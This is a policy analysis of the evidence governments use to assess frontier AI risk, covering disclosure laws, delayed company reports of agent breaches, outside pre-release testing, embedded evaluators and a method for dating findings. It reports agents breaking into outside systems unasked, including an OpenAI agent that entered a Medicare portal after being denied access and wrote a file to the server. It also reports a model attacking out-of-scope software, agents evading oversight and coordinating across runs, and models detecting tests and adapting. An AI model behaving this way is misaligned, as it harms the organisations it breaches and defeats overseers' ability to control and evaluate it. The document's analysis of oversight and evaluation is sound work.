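Some of the confidential evidence will reach the public in reduced form. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated report on critical safety incidents each year. The UN panel could cite it for the number of incidents in a year, but not for what a particular model did. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that will also report annually.

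The laws also leave a lot of misbehaviour unreported. A critical safety incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in by an agent to a foreign government's website probably doesn't qualify if nobody is hurt.

SB 53 gives an assessor one reason to trust what companies publish, since it forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the annualised figure of $47 billion given by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A false statement would probably hurt a company more by damaging its reputation than through the fine.

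On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an expert group to recommend within two months how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

### Three companies' late disclosures

A breach of someone else's computer system is a good test of whether disclosures are complete, because the victim or a government may report it even if the developer doesn't. Three companies' models carried out such breaches in the months before the UN report.

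Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured, so models that should have been attacking simulated targets could reach real ones. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The public learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened.

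A Gemini model breached an outside system in May, and Google confirmed the breach in September, between three and five months later. Fladgate reports that four companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged containment failures in September. In some of these cases the models reached live systems.

The third case is by far the best documented, because an Australian senator asked for the documents and the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. The dates in the table are from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and follow Australian time, which puts the breach on 19 June instead of 18 June.

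| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
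| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York, where it is still 23 September | 97 |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents | 157 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. The company found it during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A reporting deadline could not have shortened that period, because it would start only once the company knew what had happened. OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days, after which it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The Australian government was responsible for most of the delay in the last two weeks.

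The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an assessor could not have found this behaviour by testing the company's products. According to Information Age, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That is difficult to reconcile with the government's first account. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with that institute and two other bodies appeared "entirely normal".

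OpenAI also told the public less than it told the agency. A spokesperson said that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company's email to the agency had also said that the model read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The ability to write to a government server is more serious than the ability to read file names, even though the test file did no damage.

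The harm was small. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The case matters more as evidence of the agent's behaviour. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, but it broke in after the portal denied it access to some of the data.

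### What the UN report could have said on 1 July

The Medicare breach happened twelve days before the UN panel published its report. Google's happened in May, and at least the first of Anthropic's happened in April. The public learned of Anthropic's cases 29 days after the report and of the Medicare case 85 days after it. All three companies therefore had records of relevant events that the panel could not have cited, although OpenAI apparently did not yet know about its own.

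The panel warned about this kind of behaviour. Its members wrote that nothing in science guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence was "accumulating of cases where they already violate them". But their example was of AI systems in the laboratory that had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They mentioned no case of a model breaking into an outside organisation's systems. They also wrote that incident reporting needed to account for harm that agents cause when no person is identifiably in charge.

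The report was right about the direction of the risk but out of date on how far it had gone. A minister who read it in July would have concluded that agents sometimes disobey in experiments, and that governments should prepare for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. By then, this had already happened to several organisations, including part of a national government. The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack gave governments a real-world example.

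Anthropic's own risk ratings show the same lag. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, the day before the UN report, rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated that rating for Fable 5 and found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. Anthropic disclosed the breaches six days later. By 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low" and cited the recent incidents.

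The breaches behind the higher rating began in April, before at least two of the cards with a "very low" rating. Anthropic may not have known about the breaches when it wrote those cards. The effect on an assessor is the same either way, because a rating covers only what the company has noticed. An official who quoted the June card in August would have repeated a judgement that Anthropic was about to change.

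### An audit of thirteen companies

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public, from training data to the effects of a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100 across 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

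The fall was probably smaller than it looks, because for 2025 the team changed many of the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A new procedure that let companies supply previously unpublished information had also raised the 2024 average considerably. Still, most companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

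Most of the companies that train frontier models scored in the middle. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36, compared with 95 for IBM and 14 for xAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Assessors can learn more from the details about testing than from the totals. Companies report many tests of capabilities and risks, but they often explain their methods too briefly for anyone else to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders examine a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being able to solve similar problems, so this omission affects the benchmark results that both international reports use.

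Signing the EU's code of practice did not seem to help much with this. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies. The code may not have caused the difference, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

The index is itself out of date as a description of 2026. The team scored models such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and published the index in December 2025, before SB 53 was in force and before Anthropic published its August risk report. Some scores also depend on how much work companies put in. Seven prepared their own transparency reports, while the index team had to collect the information for Anthropic and five others.

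### Speed and selective reporting

Developers can fairly reply that nobody else publishes as much or as quickly. Even in the preprints Iacono examined, the newest model was typically about two months old, while the Opus 5.5 card appeared at launch. Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 card within two days. Without company documents, the international reports would be much further behind on capabilities and have almost nothing on internal use.

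Even prompt disclosures can be selective. According to an Axios report summarised by Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. These range from bypassing guardrails to evading monitoring, and many may be trivial. The public has details of only a handful. Assessors cannot estimate how often such behaviour occurs without the full count and some idea of how serious the remaining incidents are.

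Companies also differ widely in how much they publish. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's card for its April 2026 model, found the card "stingy" next to the very long documents that Anthropic had just issued. Companies have an incentive to publish less, because publishing many tests gives critics more to find, and a reader who counts reported problems may conclude that the most open company has the most dangerous models. Much of the evidence about internal models here comes from Anthropic because it publishes more, and that evidence may not be typical of other companies.

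A company's disclosures are harder to compare over time when its methods change. In the August risk report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with its rules on which dates a report covers and what the company may redact. Revising a badly designed threshold is reasonable, but "threshold not reached" in August may then mean something different from the same words in an earlier report, and an assessor comparing the two could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

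Companies also have money at stake in how their models look. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and that it owes the public an honest accounting. Much of the rest of the foreword describes what Claude has achieved in medicine, public health and cybersecurity. Anthropic was listing its shares on the stock market in November, when it also promoted the 90% figure for code. A company listing its shares benefits from appearing both highly capable and safe, which are the two things its documents are meant to measure.

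Developers sometimes disclose findings that hurt their commercial interests. OpenAI's announcement that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra damaged its product plans, and Fladgate notes that the company's head of safety systems publicly explained why the model fell short. Such announcements are good evidence that a company found a problem, but they provide little evidence about models that passed, because outsiders do not see how strict the test was.

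In his November post, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that the law should require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as Mathur reports. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees. Outsiders could then examine an internal model before the company had decided what to publish about it. The international panels would benefit only if those evaluators were also free to publish their findings.

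## What outside testers with early access add

A few outside organisations test frontier models before their public release. They start months earlier than most academics, and some have examined models that were never released. But they need the developer's permission to begin, and often to publish, so their results tend to come out some weeks after the developer announces the model. Governments can also restrict access. In September 2026 news outlets reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute that does much of this testing.

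### How testing before release works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with their developers. They published their first joint test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

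Companies also invite private organisations to test their models. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the testers of o3. Apollo looks for signs that models deceive the people in charge of them, and Pattern Labs tests cyber skills. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

OpenAI's testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, which leaves little time to follow up a surprising result. The testers received early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and the final launch candidates. Some also received versions without safety filters, or "helpful-only" models that answer even harmful requests. These versions show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but they provide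 little evidence of how often the public product would help.

Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts. A tester must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The outputs of non-public models are confidential, including those of any "versions and snapshots" that the public does not have on the planned publication date. Read literally, this keeps results from an early checkpoint confidential even after launch, because customers get a later version. Results from a model that is never released may stay confidential even longer, although one excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret.

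In practice, OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers may also repeat their work on the released model and publish the results without asking for approval.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment that was not tied to model releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public version limited to what the companies had approved for disclosure. It plans to repeat the process periodically, so a model that is never released would still be assessed.

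### How much time early access saves

| Tester | Model | Tested | Announced or released | Results published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 7 April | 8 May | 31 |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | By April | 7 April | April | 23 at most |
| AISI | Newer version of Mythos Preview | By May | 7 April | 13 May | 36 |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Before release | 3 September | 28 September | 25 |

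All four results appeared after the developer had announced the model, but still sooner than a typical preprint in Iacono's sample.

Without early access, there would have been almost no outside evidence about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's staff had been using it for about a month when the company announced it, so METR was testing within weeks of the start of internal use. METR published its measurement of the model's time horizon five to ten weeks after the test. The lag from first internal use to a published outside measurement was therefore about two months.

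In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. By 13 May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this checkpoint completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The model's name had not changed, so an assessor who cited "Mythos Preview" without a date or version could have meant either level of ability.

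For its September results, AISI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked software outside the scope of the exercise without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did it occasionally after AISI made the limits explicit in its instructions.

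AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and changed its behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says more broadly, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. The 29.2% is therefore good evidence that Astra was worse than its predecessors under the same conditions, but it is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour.

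Outside testers also struggle to keep up, and early access to a model saves little time if they have no test hard enough to measure it. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, but the public had been using it for about three months when the news came out in December.

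The Zero Energy models also ran without their usual safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

Some of the delay before publication is justified, because publishing a security flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers more than assessors. In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the work publicly in September.

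### Whether early results reach the international reports

AISI houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, and its testers may know how an unreleased model performs. The report's writers still cannot cite those results, because all evidence must be published, even when it comes from AISI. The testers' knowledge could influence the report informally, for instance if a colleague warned the writers that a sentence was about to go out of date, but readers would have no way to tell.

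It is less clear whether the UN panel could use unpublished results. The General Assembly's resolution does not expressly rule them out, and some panel members work for AI companies and may know about internal models through their jobs. But an employee would normally need the company's permission to share an unpublished result, the other members could not check it, and governments could not look it up.

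Outside testers therefore help these reports by publishing their results, but the reports can still be slow to use them. AISI published its May result on Mythos Preview 49 days before the UN panel's July report, early enough for the panel to use it, but the panel based its account of the model on Anthropic's own April document. If the third edition of the safety report appears in early February 2027, it will come out more than nine months after AISI's April findings, even though the series is run from AISI's own offices.

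The delay matters most for cyberattacks. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The advice was meant for companies' own security reviews, not summaries of research, but the evidence in the current safety report also stops in November 2025.

### The American request to withhold models

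In the last full week of September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's account of the Politico report (*White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

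A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A government might reasonably want this, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software is useful to whoever has it first. The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model", yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Either American testers had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

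Anthropic did not give AISI access to at least one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September, but added that the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

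The US government then reversed course, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the original request. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the story the next day, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but had no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails, which supports the *Telegraph*'s account because AISI could hardly have done this without OpenAI's help.

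Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. If the American request was the reason AISI did not get it, the restriction lasted almost six weeks. That is short, but long enough for a model to be released and a successor to be on its way. An assessor who wants to know what Mythos 5.1 could do in a cyberattack has Anthropic's system card but no AISI result to compare it with. British testers could lose access again just as quickly, since no treaty or law requires the companies to provide it.

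### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

The companies were more cautious in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

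A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of access vary a good deal.

| Company and evaluator | Access | Publication |
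|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
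| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, some of them unreleased | Public reports that can explain the limits of the work |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Transluce's own report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, gives the details of Anthropic's terms. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will also carry out two assessments at OpenAI, on alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

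Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's pilots do not, by the evaluators' own description. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge.

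The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging term for an international assessor. Transluce will examine at least one such model but cannot tell the public how the model performed. OpenAI's board committee on safety will get the complete report, though it needs an outside source less than international assessors do. Transluce can still say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

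METR's November study of research at Anthropic shows what better access can produce. The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, but METR could interview staff as well as study internal data. The result surprised even METR's own team, which had not expected AI to speed up the work substantially, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a survey that Kinniment and other METR staff published two weeks after the study, presents evaluations of public models.

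Anthropic's redactions make the study harder for others to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, though it means assessors can cite the study's conclusion but can't see much of the reasoning behind it.

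Redactions are also easier for readers to notice than what evaluators choose to leave out. The companies choose their evaluators, who know they may not be invited back. According to The Indian Express, METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being shut out.

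The pilots will probably come too late for the next safety report. If its cut-off is at the end of November 2026, following the last report's schedule, Transluce's pilot will not have started. That six-week pilot ends in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs until at least mid-March. Both could publish before the UN panel's report in May 2027 if redaction doesn't take long.

### Countries without testers of their own

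The UN panel found in its July report that most countries cannot test frontier models themselves. The main obstacles are expertise and access to the models, rather than computing costs. Engadget reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, which any government could afford. But building the network took AISI five months and required specialists, and the test needed a version of the model that OpenAI does not sell. AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, so a small country is unlikely to match its expertise or its standing with the companies.

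Such a country depends on what AISI, CAISI, METR and a few others publish. When the US government restricted AISI's access, every government that relies on AISI's results stood to lose them, despite having no part in the negotiation. The international reports can relay and explain published test results, but they cannot replace tests that nobody was allowed to run.

A government without an institute can still test released models in its own languages, as the UN panel suggests, and AISI is unlikely to do that work for it. A ministry could use an ordinary account to check whether a model gives its citizens safe medical advice, but not to find out what the model would do without its safeguards or what the company's next model can do.

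## Deciding which findings a government can rely on

Most governments can't test frontier models themselves, so they have to work out which statements in a published report still hold. In a year-old report, many usually do, but some are already wrong. An official can separate them in four steps: finding the report's evidence cut-off date, sorting each statement by type, checking it against later updates and disclosures, and judging whether the result is reliable enough for the decision at hand.

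### Reading a statement in four steps

The 2026 safety report gives its cut-off date in the introduction. The UN panel gives none, so a reader has to use the date of the newest source it cites for each statement. A number may also be much older than the cut-off, as the time horizon for GPT-5 was, so it helps to check when the researchers measured it.

It helps to read the chapter behind a finding as well as the summary. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". In the chapter on cyberattacks, they explain that the organisers of a competition had planted these flaws. The agent also found some unplanned flaws, but nobody knows what share of them it found. Most sections of the report also have a passage on evidence gaps, and reading these is the quickest way to find the weak points.

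Next, the official sorts the statement by type. The speeds in the table are rough judgements, and the examples come from the February 2026 report.

| Type of statement | Example | What puts it out of date | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Leading models score over 80% on graduate-level science questions | A better model | Weeks or months |
| "AI cannot yet" | AI cannot independently carry out projects lasting several days | One counterexample | Months, without warning |
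| Adoption figure | At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly | Growth, or a new definition | About a year |
| Safeguard performance | Users can sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request | New safeguards or new attacks | About a year for the general picture, one release for a success rate |
| Causal mechanism | Training can reward behaviour that developers did not want | A different way of training | Years |
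| Limit of testing | Tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use | A better way of testing | Years |

The third step depends on the type of finding. The reader needs the newest result on the same test to check a score, but one well-documented counterexample is enough to show that an "AI cannot yet" statement is out of date. Key updates and thematic briefs are the easiest places to start, followed by system cards, outside testers' results and incident disclosures. Finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because companies took three months or more to disclose some of this year's breaches.

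Finally, the official considers what would happen if the finding were wrong. A cybersecurity agency that underestimates AI may leave systems exposed, so it should treat an old capability score as the minimum that current AI can do. If a labour ministry overestimates AI, it may stop training people for jobs that still need them, so it should give more weight to studies of real work than to test scores, even if the studies are older.

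### Why some findings last longer

A capability score in these reports is usually the best result so far, and any new frontier model might beat it. A statement that AI cannot yet do something is easier to overturn because it has to hold for every model, including those that companies have not released. Suppose, for illustration, that ten frontier models come out in a year and each has a 10% chance of refuting the statement. Any one model would probably not refute it, but the chance that it still holds at the end of the year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

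Adoption figures change more gradually. A minimum such as "at least 700 million" stays true as adoption grows, but a maximum will eventually become false. Bengio and colleagues write that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* repeated that figure when it covered the report's presentation at Daystar University in Kenya. The figure is more useful there than the global total, but it is also more likely to need replacing.

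A figure's definition can matter more than its date. Besides the 700 million, the introduction to the 2026 edition gives a figure of "almost a billion" people who use general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

A safeguard's success rate applies to one model and one set of attacks. Developers and attackers both improve, so the rate can rise or fall. The general finding, that safeguards stop many but not all harmful requests, has changed less than the individual rates.

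Findings about causal mechanisms stay useful longest because they don't depend on which model is best. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach the location instead of collecting the coin. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. A more capable model can make the same kinds of mistake if developers train it in similar ways. But knowing the mechanism isn't enough for an investigator to conclude that it caused a particular incident.

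### Three statements, read in December 2026

In the chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that nobody had yet reported a real cyberattack carried out entirely by a general-purpose AI system. There were signs that this "not yet" statement would not last. On the same page, they mention a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions.

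The Hugging Face breach in July made this statement out of date, because nobody directed the agents' individual steps. The statement covered only what others had reported, so it stayed literally true until Hugging Face disclosed the breach, a little over five months after the report came out. Anthropic's models had already begun breaching outside systems in April.

The assessment also attributed the limit to agents losing track of what they were doing and being unable to recover from simple errors. Those reasons have weakened as well, since GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. But the July breach happened during a test that went wrong, so it does not show that criminals now run whole attacks without people. A defence ministry should plan for attacks with little human involvement, while a police force that wants to know how criminals work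 today needs other evidence.

The statement on loss of control needs more care because international reports define the term differently. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's staff stopped the agents, so the July breach does not meet that definition. The UN panel's definition is broader, requiring only that people can no longer control a system reliably. Two officials using different reports could therefore disagree about whether the breach was a loss of control.

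Even on the narrower definition, later events have weakened the argument behind the statement. The argument relied partly on agents failing at long tasks, but the longest measured time horizon has since risen from about two hours to roughly 16. It also relied on the claim that when models behave in worrying ways, they usually fail in basic ways or someone detects them. But OpenAI took more than two months to notice that its agents were communicating across separate runs, and dpa-AFX reported that some of those agents "sacrificed" themselves for the benefit of the group.

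The 2026 edition lists seven capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. The July agents showed at least three of them outside a laboratory experiment: acting autonomously, deceiving people and evading oversight. Another of the seven is a system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. The 2026 edition reports that models could not reliably complete key steps in this process, such as passing identity checks to rent computers, and the panel's press release on the breach does not mention copying. As of December, it is fair to conclude that current systems have more of the necessary capabilities than the report describes, but nobody has shown that they have all of them. The sentence is no longer a good reason for officials to postpone rules on containing agents.

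The third statement is that a model's results in tests before release are an unreliable guide to how useful or dangerous it will be in practice, a problem known as the evaluation gap. This is still sound. Bengio and colleagues support it with a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

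Evidence from December also supports the statement. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, which summarises a story from The Decoder. Only a test that predicts real behaviour well would refute the statement, and more capable models may widen the gap.

The individual results behind the statement will go out of date sooner than the statement itself. The finding that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% applies to the tools they used then, and newer tools may well speed them up. An official can keep telling a minister that a test score is poor evidence of safety, but should check that the 19% figure still holds before repeating it.

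### What states use the reports for

A finding that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

| Use | What the state needs | How old the evidence can be | Can a report based on published literature supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary for talks | Definitions that other states accept | Several years | Yes |
| Basis for domestic law | Causes of harm and weaknesses of current tests | One to three years | Yes, except for numerical limits |
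| Trigger for emergency action | News of a particular event or test result | Hours or days | No |
| Knowledge of a rival's systems | Capabilities that the rival has not published | As new as possible | No |

Negotiators mostly need shared definitions, and the reports are useful for this even when their numbers are old, because a definition of an AI agent still applies when a better agent comes out. But the reports do not settle every term. Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that they use "systemic risks" differently from the EU AI Act, and the two international reports differ on loss of control.

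The authority of these findings also varies by country. China is among the 29 nations with a nominee on the safety report's Expert Advisory Panel, but the United States is not. The report still reflects American expertise because many American researchers contributed to it, but the US government has less reason to feel bound by it.

Lawmakers have to write rules that will still work years later. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Legal limits on training compute have already become less effective, because a model trained below the limit can become more capable than lawmakers expected if it uses more computing power when it answers. A parliament can avoid this problem by requiring testing and reporting in law and letting a regulator set the numerical limits, which it can change quickly.

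The 2026 edition includes four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030 that are useful for testing a draft law. In the slowest, AI can do tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. In the second, it is a useful assistant that still struggles to learn new skills. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace and AI handles many professional tasks that take a month. In the fastest, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The OECD considers all four plausible, so a law that makes sense in only one of them depends on a forecast that the experts decline to make.

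Annual reports are too infrequent to alert governments to an emergency, but they can help states agree beforehand on what would count as one. Several developers use "if-then" commitments, under which a particular test result triggers stronger safeguards. States could do something similar, and dpa-AFX reports that Guterres noted a call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would need results directly from companies or testers, because a panel would publish them too late for states to act.

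The reports are least useful for learning about a rival. They rely on published evidence, and a government or company can choose not to publish its best results. The UN panel may not assess military AI. Even diplomatic agreements can leave no written record for assessors to use. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The only public source was a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement.

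### Why host states know more

States that host developers can ask them for information, and the companies have commercial and legal reasons to cooperate. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, eight days after the UN panel's report. US officials had also directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about cyberattacks.

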